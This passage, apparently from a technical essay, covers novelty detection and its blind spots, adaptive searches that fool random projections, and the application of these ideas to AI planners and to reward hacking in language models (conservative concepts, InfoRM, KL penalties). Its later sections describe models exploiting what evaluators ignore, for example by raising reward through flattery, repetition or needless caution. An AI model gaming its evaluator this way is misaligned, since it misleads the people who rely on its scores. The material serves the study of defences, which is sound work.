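CLIPN's results show how much this condition matters. It did well on cars and food and poorly on facial expressions. According to Yang, Yu and Desell, its pretraining data included many car photographs with captions naming the make and model, and its food captions also matched the test images well. But the word "angry" often accompanied pictures without a human face, such as an angry fist.

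Further training can undo some of the benefit. Yang, Kar and colleagues measured the share of novel images accepted at the 95% setting. They tested DINOv2, the network that SubspaceAD uses, without further training and scored its features by nearest neighbours. It accepted 0.9% of images from other domains and 79.7% of images of novel classes from the same domain. A pretrained ResNet fine-tuned on the normal classes accepted 38.9% and 61.8%, respectively. Each network did better on one task, but they differ in more than fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

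They therefore propose using both kinds of features. A nearest-neighbour filter on the unchanged DINOv2 features first rejects images that lie farther out than 99% of the training images. A second detector then checks the rest using features trained on the labels. They report that the filter resolves the failure on images from other domains, though the filter can't restore a distinction that both networks have discarded.

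### Testing an encoder's losses

An analyst can test whether features preserve a specific distinction, such as that between clean and rusty screws. The analyst freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier to separate examples of each using only the features. If the classifier succeeds on new screws, the features contain information about rust. If it fails, the information may be absent or in a form that this classifier can't use. Even if the classifier succeeds, a density-based detector may still miss rust, because larger variations can outweigh the difference, as happens to A in nearest-neighbour distances.

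The analyst can also search for different inputs that the encoder maps to nearly the same features. The Jacobian at a given image can be used to find small changes that barely affect the features. To find larger changes, an optimizer can start from a clearly abnormal image and adjust it until its features match those of a normal one, while keeping the abnormality. Bouman and Heskes suggest a similar search for autoencoders whose codes have too many dimensions for a grid search. Finding such an image proves that a blind spot exists, but not that real anomalies will fall in it. A failed search is only weak evidence that there is no blind spot, since the optimizer may have missed it.

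Normal examples alone are not enough to determine whether an encoder distinguishes faults from normal parts. Suppose two encoders produce the same features for every normal input, but one gives a certain fault its own features and the other gives it the features of a normal part. Their densities and false-alarm rates on normal data are then identical. Zhan and colleagues point out that even an encoder that gives every training example a distinct code may give the same code to different inputs that lie between those examples.

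Holding out known classes, as in the adjacent test, gives direct evidence about novelty that resembles those classes, but it can't cover kinds that nobody has recorded yet. Yang, Yu and Desell give the example that a collection of diseases compiled today cannot include diseases that have yet to appear.

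## Candidates chosen by a search that sees the scores

Most of the anomalies discussed so far arose independently of the detector, as a worn bearing or a new disease does. Other candidates reach the detector because someone searched for a point it would accept. A fraudster may try small payments to see which go through, and an engineer may adjust a design until it passes an automatic check.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee covers a new point only if the point doesn't depend on the random matrix. Whether a search breaks this condition depends on when the searcher chooses the candidates and what they know about the matrix.

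### A list fixed in advance

Suppose the searcher writes down $N$ candidates before the analyst draws the matrix. The detector then scores them all, and the searcher submits the one with the lowest score. That choice depends on the matrix, but the list does not, so the union bound covers the whole list. With $n$ training points there are $Nn$ distances, and all of them stay within a relative error of $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

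$$k \;\ge\; \frac{2\ln(2Nn/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

If the distances are accurate for every candidate, they are accurate for the one the search selects. For 10,000 training points, a distortion of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, a million candidates require about 12,100 dimensions and a billion require about 15,100.

When the data is reduced to far fewer dimensions, choosing the lowest-scoring candidate seriously weakens the detector. The earlier detector that whitened the running example and projected it to 20 dimensions missed an anomaly 20 standard deviations from the mean for about 1.4% of projection matrices. By symmetry, any one matrix misses about 1.4% of anomalies that lie this far out in random directions. Of 1,000 such candidates, about 14 would pass, and the lowest-scoring candidate would almost certainly be one of them.

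### A search guided by earlier scores

Most searches use the last score to choose the next candidate. That score depends on the matrix, so the next candidate does too. Cherapanamjeri and Nelson (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Distance Estimation* that the usual guarantee then no longer holds.

Woodruff and Zhou (2026) illustrate this in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* with a projection onto one dimension whose $d$ weights are each +1 or −1 at random. The squared projection estimates a point's squared length, and for a point fixed in advance it is correct on average. But a point whose coordinates equal the weights has a squared length of $d$ and a squared projection of $d^2$, so with 100 dimensions the estimate is 100 times too large. A point fixed in advance has only a $2^{-100}$ chance of matching all the signs, but a search that uses earlier answers to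 gain information about the weights can be much more likely to find a match.

Inputs can come to depend on the random weights even if nobody is trying to fool the system. Woodruff and Zhou describe a network operator that reroutes traffic whenever a compressed summary looks suspicious. Each rerouting changes the traffic that the operator measures next, so later inputs depend on the weights.

### Bounds for hidden projections

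The theory of linear sketches covers how long a hidden projection can withstand such a search. A linear sketch is a fixed projection used to estimate a property of the original vector, here its length. The searcher submits vectors and receives answers from a responder, but never sees the $k \times d$ projection matrix. The responder has access only to the projection of each vector.

In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, first presented in 2013, Hardt and Woodruff (2018) proved that a search can find inputs on which a linear sketch fails, even when the task is easy. The responder must answer "short" if a vector's length is at most 1 and "long" if it is at least $B$, which could be 1,000. Either answer is acceptable in between. The result holds for any matrix whose number of rows, $k$, is at most the data's dimension, $d$, minus a multiple of $\log(dB)$. Using a number of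 questions that is at most a fixed power of $kB$, the search finds, with high probability, a distribution of vectors on which the responder errs with constant probability.

Such errors are possible because a long vector along a discarded direction has the same projection as the zero vector, so no amount of computing power can distinguish the two using only their projections.

That proof used vectors with arbitrary real coordinates. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to matrices and inputs made of integers of bounded size, so it still applies when a computer stores numbers with finite precision.

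In *The Cost of Compression*, Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) reduced the number of questions to about $k^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, when $d$ is at least of order $k^2$. Under their theorem, either a constant fraction of the answers have a relative error above a chosen $\alpha$, or the search produces a vector on which the best estimator for its questions is badly wrong. In the second case, the actual responder may still answer correctly, because it may use a different estimator.

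In this result, the searcher can draw all the questions before seeing any answer, and only the final vector depends on the answers. With enough dimensions, a searcher can therefore safely pick the best-scoring candidate from a fixed list, but cannot safely use the scores to construct one new candidate.

*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, October 2026) proves that the actual responder makes errors. The theorem holds for every fixed matrix with $d > 40k$, even if the responder has unlimited computing power, knows the matrix and the search method, and changes its rule after every answer. At constant accuracy, asking about $k^2$ questions, up to a logarithmic factor, gives a 90% chance of a run of questions in which nearly half the answers have a substantial relative error. For yes-or-no answers, no theorem could guarantee an error rate much above half, because a responder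 that flips a coin is wrong at most half the time.

Known defences maintain constant accuracy for about $k^2$ questions, so the two bounds match up to logarithmic factors. The proof is very recent, and Cohen and Stemmer used language models to help write it, so it would be valuable for others to check it.

When rough answers are enough, this limit is far lower than the limit for a fixed list. With $k = 7{,}894$ dimensions and a distortion of 0.5, the union bound covers the lengths of more than $10^{140}$ vectors fixed in advance, whereas $k^2$ is only 62 million. The limit is even lower without a defence. Ahmadian and colleagues cite earlier searches that misled the standard estimator, the length of the projection itself, with a number of questions proportional to $k$.

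### A known projection

A searcher who knows the projection doesn't need scores to find the directions it discards. If an analyst fits PCA to public data, anyone can recompute the components and find those directions (95 in the running example).

A random matrix offers no more protection than PCA if its seed appears in published code, because the Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee doesn't cover points chosen by a searcher who knows the matrix. Keeping PCA's training data private helps only partly, since a searcher with similar data can estimate the components. The bounds for hidden matrices also apply to PCA.

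Woodruff and Zhou describe a partial defense for integer data. Cryptographic methods can make bad inputs too hard for a searcher with limited computing power to find, even if the searcher can see the matrix. But for entries of size up to $M$, the resulting length estimates can be off by a factor of $M\sqrt{d/k}$, which is about 113 when $d$ = 1,000,000 dimensions are reduced to $k$ = 7,894 and entries go up to 10.

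### What carries over to novelty detectors

The theorems apply most directly to detectors whose score approximates a distance in the original space, such as the distance from the mean after a random projection. They still apply if the detector hides the score and reports only "accept" or "reject".

These theorems support fewer conclusions about a Mahalanobis distance that the analyst computes after projecting, since that score doesn't estimate the original vector's length. A search could still exploit a discarded direction, but the theorems don't give the number of scores needed to find one. They also don't cover neural encoders. Ahmadian and colleagues see a structural resemblance to attacks on image classifiers, but Cohen and Stemmer list nonlinear representations as an open problem.

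The errors counted in the theorems also include both underestimated and overestimated distances. A searcher who wants acceptance benefits only when an anomaly's distance is underestimated. Overestimating a normal point's distance produces a false alarm. If nearly half the answers in a run are wrong, the run could therefore contain fewer accepted anomalies than that figure suggests.

The running example doesn't meet the size condition in Cohen and Stemmer's theorem, because it projects 100 dimensions down to 20, which makes $d$ only $5k$. Data with a million dimensions reduced to 7,894 do meet it. Falling short of the condition isn't much reassurance, though, because Ahmadian and colleagues misled simple estimators in experiments with $d$ only two to five times $k$.

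The theorems describe a capable search over arbitrary vectors. A real search may be less capable, or able to produce only plausible inputs. Cherapanamjeri, Silwal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust Algorithms on Adaptive Inputs from Bounded Adversaries* for studying searchers with such limits.

If someone can tamper with only 20 of the 100 sensors in the running example, a Gaussian projection to 20 dimensions almost surely registers every change to those readings, because no discarded direction lies entirely within them. If they can tamper with 21, at least one combination of changes leaves the projected values unchanged. Restricting a search to plausible inputs therefore rules out changes that the projection misses only if those inputs vary in few enough independent ways. Even a change that the projection registers may be too small after projection to trigger an alarm.

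### Fresh randomness

The simplest defence is to draw a new matrix for every score, so that no candidate depends on the matrix that scores it. According to *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020), the memory needed by algorithms that process data streams grows like $\log m$ for $m$ questions fixed in advance, while the simple defence against adaptive questions multiplies memory by about $m$. A novelty detector must also project the original training examples again and refit its density for each new matrix. Hardt and Woodruff point out that a new matrix may be impossible to use if only a compressed form of the input survives.

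Redrawing the matrix also gives the searcher more chances. If the 20-dimensional detector gets a new matrix for every submission, a searcher who submits the same anomaly 50 times has about an even chance of getting it accepted.

It is safer to let the search run against one projection and test only its final choice with a matrix drawn afterwards. The same anomaly then has a 1.4% chance of passing the final test, however many scores the searcher saw. This works only if the searcher can't keep submitting new final choices.

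### Noisy answers

Another defence adds noise to hide the random matrices. It adapts differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's record can affect a published statistic. Here, independent random projections take the place of the records, and each produces an estimate. The system reports a noisy median of these estimates, which reveals little about any one projection.

The total leakage grows roughly as the square root of the number of answers. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that a system can therefore answer $Q$ adaptive questions with about $\sqrt Q$ copies instead of $Q$, up to a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 questions, that is on the order of 100 copies. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) uses the same approach to find neighbours.

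This defence needs many rows when high accuracy is required. A copy with relative error $\alpha$ needs about $1/\alpha^2$ rows, so $k$ rows provide about $\alpha^2 k$ copies, enough to answer about $\alpha^4k^2$ questions. With 7,894 rows and an error of 10%, that gives 79 copies and about 6,200 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Cohen and Stemmer's search needs about $\alpha^2k^2$ questions, or 620,000. They show that a responder that remembers earlier questions can close this gap when $k$ is at least about $1/\alpha^4$, but their argument relies on an unpublished manuscript.

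Ahmadian and colleagues tested noise on projections to 100, 250 and 1,000 dimensions. Estimators with little or no noise were more accurate at first, but the search made them inaccurate sooner. The error grew roughly with the square root of the number of questions, and adding noise or dimensions slowed that growth. With 100 dimensions, the most noise would raise the typical error on an ordinary vector's length from about 7% to 12%.

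### Guarantees for every point

Some methods avoid limiting the number of questions by making the guarantee hold for every point at once. Cherapanamjeri and Nelson keep a pool of about $d$ random projections. With high probability, at least 90% of the pool estimates a vector's length correctly, whichever vector the searcher chooses. For each question, the system picks a few projections at random and reports their median estimate. If it picks 25, the median can be wrong only if at least 13 of them are wrong, which happens at most about once in six million questions about a single length.

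The pool takes up slightly more memory than the original data, so this defence saves time but not memory. *Uniform Approximations for Randomized Hadamard Transforms with Applications* (2022) gives a faster way to build such a system and considers searchers who may even know its random matrices.

For kernel density estimates, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use a fixed list again. If both the density and its estimate change slowly, accuracy at the points of a fine grid implies accuracy between them. The analyst can fix the grid in advance. The logarithm of its size and the main overhead both grow in proportion to $d$. The guarantee covers only points whose density exceeds a chosen floor, so it leaves out the most extreme anomalies.

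*Optimal terminal dimensionality reduction in Euclidean space* (2018) shows that a nonlinear map into about $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions can approximately preserve the distances from $n$ training points to every point in space. No linear projection to fewer dimensions can do this, because it discards some directions. The nonlinear map also gives some different points the same code, but only if their distances from each training point are nearly equal, so a nearest-neighbour detector would give them similar scores anyway.

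This map takes much more computation to evaluate than a matrix multiplication. Earlier methods solved an optimization problem with about $n$ constraints for each new point. *Terminal Embeddings in Sublinear Time* (Cherapanamjeri and Nelson, 2021) reduced the time per point to one that grows slightly more slowly than $n$, plus the time to read the point.

### Limits on questions

An analyst can also limit how many scores a searcher sees. For an undefended projection, the limit should be well below $k$. If noise is added to the scores, the limit can rise towards $\alpha^4k^2$, but the theory doesn't give the constants, so the analyst would have to find a safe number by testing.

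A strict limit also stops legitimate searches, such as an engineer's attempt to improve a design over a million trials. The limit has to count scores given to different people who might share them, as well as ordinary feedback that influences later inputs. Cohen and Stemmer suggest, as a subject for research, replacing the projection from time to time to make what a searcher has learned about the old one less useful. They don't prove how many more questions this would allow.

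## Judging outcomes conservatively from a reduced description

An AI system that carries out tasks for people also searches for outcomes that someone will accept, and it may consider far more candidates than a fraudster could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, proposed restricting such a search with a conservative concept. *Conservative concept boundary*, his article on the explanatory website Arbital, introduces the idea with numbers. A user says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of some concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it admits −1 and $9^{999}$. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and admits only nine numbers. A list of the four approved numbers admits even fewer, but it isn't a simple rule and it excludes every new number.

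### The burrito problem

In the entry's main example, an AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five things that aren't burritos. If none of the ten was poisoned, the simplest rule that separates them need not mention poison. The trainer could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as bad, but the new rule might still allow ricin. If the trainer adds ricin too, the rule might allow radioactive iodine-131. With a conservative concept, the trainer shouldn't have to think of every poison. The five good burritos contain no poison, so a rule that stays close to them would also exclude poisons that nobody had thought to label.

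A commenter on the entry asked whether the idea amounts to a simple classifier that avoids false acceptances. Yudkowsky replied that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the trainer doesn't know about, so the AI should stay very close to the approved examples. A later comment still described the proposal as roughly a simple classifier that penalizes false acceptances a hundred times as heavily as false rejections. But that penalty applies only to labelled examples, so if no example contains ricin, training doesn't penalize accepting ricin, however large the weight.

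This is almost novelty detection, with approved outcomes as the normal examples. Both involve finding a small region that covers the examples. Requiring the region to be simple serves the same purpose as smoothing a density estimate, since a kernel estimator with an extremely narrow kernel would accept only exact copies of its training data.

### An approved region without limits

Suppose the system describes each outcome by a list of measurements and approves it when a detector gives the projected measurements a low enough score. The approved region then extends without limit along every discarded direction. This rule is not a conservative concept, because adding an upper and a lower limit along even one of those directions would exclude far more outcomes and make the rule only slightly more complicated.

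As an example, we use 200 approved burritos, each described by 21 weights in grams. Tortilla, rice, beans, meat and cheese each have a standard deviation of 15 grams, and 14 seasonings each have a standard deviation of 0.5 grams. These 19 weights are independent and Gaussian. The other two weights, for coriander and a toxin, are zero in every approved burrito. We assume that 0.1 milligrams of the toxin is lethal.

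The five main ingredients account for 99.7% of the variance, so the 99% rule keeps those and drops everything else. The toxin has an eigenvalue of zero, so even a rule that keeps 100% of the variance drops it, because 19 other components hold all the variance. A density on the leading components gives a burrito the same score whether it contains no toxin or a thousand lethal doses.

The reconstruction error includes the toxin, but it sums the squares of amounts in grams. Approved burritos have an average error of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and all of this error comes from the seasonings. A lethal dose of 0.0001 grams adds $0.0001^2$, or one hundred-millionth. An otherwise average burrito would need 1.9 grams of toxin, about 19,000 lethal doses, to reach the threshold that gives 1% false alarms.

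Analysts usually correct for unequal units by dividing each measurement by its standard deviation, but the toxin's standard deviation is zero. Some software leaves a constant column unscaled, and some analysts delete such columns before they start. Recording the toxin in micrograms would solve the problem, because a lethal dose would then add 10,000 to the error. But an analyst would choose that unit only if they already knew that tiny amounts mattered.

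Random measurement error can help here. If the toxin readings had a random error of one microgram, they would vary slightly between approved burritos. The analyst could then standardize them, and a lethal dose would be 100 standard deviations from the mean. An instrument that rounds to the nearest milligram would not help, because it would read zero for a lethal dose.

### When nobody measured the toxin

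If the description doesn't include the toxin, no choice of projection or score can reveal it, because the residual measures only what the projection removed from the description. A photograph has this problem, since a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical.

Yudkowsky therefore wants the concept to cover the causes of the AI's observations instead of the observations. The AI would use its model of the world to infer what the burritos in the photographs were like, and draw the boundary around those inferred burritos. This works only if the model represents the relevant difference. A model that describes burritos only by their visible ingredients would put both burritos at the same point.

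How a burrito was made can provide evidence about properties that nobody measured. The entry describes conservative planning, in which the AI prefers to buy ingredients from a shop and cook them, as people normally do, over building a burrito with nanomachinery. If the usual process rarely produces poisonous burritos, another burrito made the same way is probably safe, even without a toxin test. However, the AI also rejects every new process, including safer ones. A description of a process also leaves things out. For example, two deliveries with identical invoices can contain different beans.

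### The argument and its premises

The case against judging outcomes from a reduced description rests on four premises:

1. Approval ignores some of the ways in which outcomes can differ.
2. The planner can change outcomes in those ways.
3. Some of those changes are harmful.
4. Optimization makes the harmful changes more likely than they would be by chance.

The first premise always holds for a linear projection to fewer dimensions when the detector scores only the projected point. It also holds for continuous neural encoders with fewer outputs than inputs, and feature collapse can make their losses severe. A detector that also uses the residual has some sensitivity to every measured direction, but one that flags a poison only above 19,000 lethal doses is little better than one that ignores it.

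A usable concept has to allow some variation, or no sixth burrito could pass, but it can limit that variation instead of ignoring it. Suppose the rule allows each of the 19 varying weights to lie up to 3.5 standard deviations from its mean, and allows one microgram of toxin. More than 99% of new burritos made in the usual way would pass. For 10,000 independent Gaussian measurements, limits of 4.9 standard deviations would still pass 99%. There is a stronger case for ignoring things that don't matter, such as the day of the week on which somebody made the burrito, because limits on those would reject good outcomes for no benefit. But deciding which things don't matter requires knowledge that the approved examples don't contain.

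The planner's options determine whether it can move outcomes along the ignored directions. A planner that can only order from a restaurant menu has little opportunity to add a toxin, while one that can design its own production process has much more. The premise that a planner can move outcomes along these directions therefore becomes more plausible as systems become more capable.

Most of the changes PCA ignores are probably harmless, such as a different fold in the tortilla. But some measurements may never vary because people hold them constant to avoid harm. Cooks vary the amount of rice, for example, but keep the amount of poison at zero. PCA treats such measurements as unimportant because they don't vary. Other measurements stay constant only because nobody had a reason to change them, so low variance is weak evidence that changing a measurement would be dangerous.

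The fourth premise needs an extra condition. Suppose one approved candidate burrito in 1,000 is poisonous and the planner picks the candidate with the longest shelf life. If the poison doesn't affect shelf life, the chosen burrito is poisonous one time in 1,000, however many candidates there are. Now suppose shelf life is Gaussian and the poison is a preservative that raises the average shelf life of poisonous burritos by three standard deviations.

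| Approved candidates | Chance that the chosen one is poisonous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% |

Optimization therefore favours harmful changes that also help with the goal. It may also favour changes that make approval easier to get. A planner that sees the approval scores can learn which changes the detector ignores, as the theorems on adaptive inputs show for linear sketches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a related point about language models optimized against an automatic evaluator. A model's distance from its original behaviour can limit the evaluator's error, but it can't by itself rank optimization methods by vulnerability, because the behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring defect lies.

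Yudkowsky acknowledges much of this risk in his entry, warning that even a simple, conservative concept could include some dangerous instances and that a powerful search might find them. Projection makes this worse because the concept then also includes every outcome that differs from an approved one only in the discarded directions.

### A judge instead of a narrow rule

Paul Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, questioned in a comment whether conservative concepts need separate work. He considered it hopeless to expect an AI to generalize "burrito" from examples in the way people intend. The alternative he described starts with a judge, a process that people can actually run to decide whether something is a burrito. A learner that the judge rewards would have its own reason to be cautious, because if "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, the learner can earn high rewards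 by producing only definite burritos.

Yudkowsky replied that conservative generalization seemed much simpler than defining an ideal criterion for burritos. He also raised the possibility of poisons that the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the producer. If it examines 1% of the burritos, it can put 50 times as much effort into each one as the producer did and still use only half the producer's total effort. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

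One advantage a judge has over a fixed projection is that it can look at a burrito before deciding what to measure. If a burrito keeps unusually well, the judge can test it for preservatives. But like the projection, the judge misses whatever its tests don't register. Checking 1% of burritos is enough to train a learner out of a mistake it makes repeatedly, but it would miss a single lethal burrito 99% of the time. Where one failure is unacceptable, something still has to screen every outcome.

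### What the remedies reject

A residual test in grams rejects a harmless burrito and accepts a poisoned one. Five grams of coriander, which is absent from the approved examples, adds 25 to the reconstruction error and triggers an alarm, but a lethal dose of toxin weighs too little to trigger one.

An alarm on directions that never varied in training would catch both. The analyst lists every measurement that was constant in the approved examples and flags any burrito that changes one of them. This detects the toxin at any dose the instrument registers, and nobody has to know that it is poisonous. But the alarm also rejects good burritos with harmless extras that the approved examples lacked. Suppose there are 100 such extras, like coriander, each present in 1% of good burritos, independently of the others. With five approved examples, the alarm would reject 62% of new good burritos on average.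 With 200 examples it would reject 13%, and with 500 only 0.7%. Adding examples doesn't weaken detection of the toxin, as long as no approved burrito contains it.

The analyst can reject far fewer good outcomes by choosing measurements based on possible harm. The analyst expresses each dangerous substance as a fraction of its harmful dose and rejects a burrito if any fraction exceeds, say, one tenth. This test accepts the burrito with coriander and rejects the one with the toxin. But it requires a list of dangerous substances, which the conservative concept was supposed to make unnecessary. The measurements also have to distinguish dangerous forms of a substance from harmless ones. The total weight of iodine, for example, wouldn't distinguish iodine-131 from the ordinary iodine in table salt. A broader test, such as whether the food kills cultured cells, would detect many unlisted poisons,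 though not all.

Another option is to treat exceptional success as a warning. Yudkowsky suggests a definition of conservatism that would exclude an otherwise conservative outcome if no other such outcome had some special property the planner was searching for. He notes that this might cause strange problems, since every planned event is special in that the AI planned it. A simple version limits how well an outcome can score on the goal. In the shelf-life example, the planner could reject any burrito that keeps longer than 99% of harmless ones. With a million candidates, the chance of choosing a poisonous burrito then falls from over 99% to about 1.2%, but the planner also rejects the 1% of harmless burritos that keep longest.

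The AI can refer a flagged outcome to a person instead of rejecting it. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI marks the unusual steps in a plan, such as the use of a nanomachine, and asks the user to check them first. The person could then approve the burrito with coriander. With 200 approved examples, the alarm on constant measurements would send the person about 125 of every 1,000 good burritos. If one burrito in 10,000 were poisonous, the person would see roughly 1,250 harmless ones for each dangerous one, and might stop checking carefully. Referral also doesn't help if the detector raises no alarm, or if the person has only the photograph that the detector used.

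### Distance in a reward model's features

Researchers have tested related ideas on language models, which developers often train with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. Reward hacking occurs when the language model raises its score without giving better answers. Here the reward model corresponds to the burrito rule, and training corresponds to the search.

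Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended InfoRM, a method they had first presented in 2024. InfoRM compresses each prompt and answer into a code of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from that code. Training maximizes

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the text, $S$ its code and $Y$ the human preference. The first term rewards information that predicts the preference, and the second penalizes everything else. The compression therefore deliberately discards what doesn't help to predict which answer people prefer.

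The reference examples are answers that the language model gave before this stage of training. Miao and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the codes of these answers and subtract $\gamma D$ from the reward, where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance of a new answer's code from the Gaussian's mean. The best $\gamma$ was 0.1. They also flag an answer if a distance at least as large as its own would occur less than 1% of the time under the Gaussian. With 128 numbers in each code, the squared distance averages 128 under the Gaussian, and the cutoff is about 168.

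GPT-4 compared answers from InfoRM with and without the penalty, using four language models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. On prompts that tested harmlessness, the version with the penalty won 35% to 44% of comparisons and lost 16% to 20%. On prompts that tested helpfulness, it won 26% to 32% and lost 19% to 28%. The rest were ties.

In plots covering 15 datasets, hacked answers lay much farther from the reference answers than other answers. The groups overlapped heavily under ordinary Euclidean distance, which fits the earlier finding that low-variance directions can carry the useful signal. In the features of a standard reward model, outliers didn't reliably indicate hacking, so the result depends on this particular compression.

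The definition of hacking was also narrow. GPT-4 applied the label to answers that were very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off the subject. These faults are easy to see in the text, so the results provide little evidence about subtle factual errors or security flaws in code. The true false-alarm rate on ordinary answers could also be higher than the 1% threshold implies, because Miao and colleagues removed outlying answers before the test to make the reference data more Gaussian.

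If human raters rarely notice a certain kind of security flaw, the flaw doesn't help predict their preferences, and the compression may discard it. Flawed and sound programs would then get the same reward and the same distance, because both scores are computed from the compressed representation. A change that doesn't alter this representation can't raise the reward, so training doesn't directly favour it. The danger is a change that affects both the features the representation keeps and those it discards. For example, a more confident tone might raise the reward while keeping the distance within the normal range, but also introduce false claims that the representation doesn't capture.

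The penalty also discourages distance without setting a limit. In their theoretical analysis, Miao and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of the code. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the reward among the reference answers. Moving the code $t$ standard deviations in the most rewarding direction raises the reward by $t\sigma_r$ and the penalty by at most $t\gamma$. If $\sigma_r$ is greater than $\gamma$, going farther always raises the reward more than the penalty. Actual reward models aren't linear and a language model can't produce every possible code, which may be why the measured share of outliers stayed low.

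A score similar to reconstruction error also helps a system choose among many generated answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. For each new answer, they subtracted a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 candidates.

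| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus prediction error | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Although the small network had trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, it transferred to other kinds of question. Ignoring the reward worked best on two of the three tests, which shows how misleading the reward had become. The choice of features also mattered. On GSM8K, a version that predicted a random network's features reached at most 74.9%.

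Yu and colleagues took their typical answers from the language model itself, without checking whether they were correct. The method therefore treats the model's usual mistakes as normal, and about 19% of the chosen GSM8K answers were still wrong. Yu and colleagues also criticize an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original one, for rejecting better answers that are slightly unusual.

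Staying close to familiar answers may not prevent reward hacking. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model, varying the strength of a setting meant to keep the model near its starting point, then optimized each version against a group of reward models. The version with the strongest setting gave answers closest to the reward models' training data but had the most hacking damage, 145.8 on their measure compared with 43.0 and 31.1. This is weak evidence, because three results fall into any given order one time in six by chance, and the underlying measurements fluctuated widely during training.

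*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a clearer reason for doubt. Developers commonly penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The survey points out that a model can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on this total. If the original model flattered the user in 1% of its answers, flattering in all of them could produce a divergence of as little as $\ln 100$, or 4.6. That is less than 0.01 per token (a word or part of a word) in a 500-token answer. A small but important change can therefore contribute little to the total, as the toxin did to the reconstruction error.

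The alternative is to name harmful changes as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model read answers periodically during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A second model applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward alone eventually lowered scores on outside tests, while the penalties allowed longer training and better results. The penalties work like the list of poisons, except that they are added to during the search. This suits training, where a bad answer can be discarded before anyone relies on it, but it wouldn't protect someone who had already eaten a harmful burrito. It also can't penalize a fault that the model reading the answers doesn't recognize.
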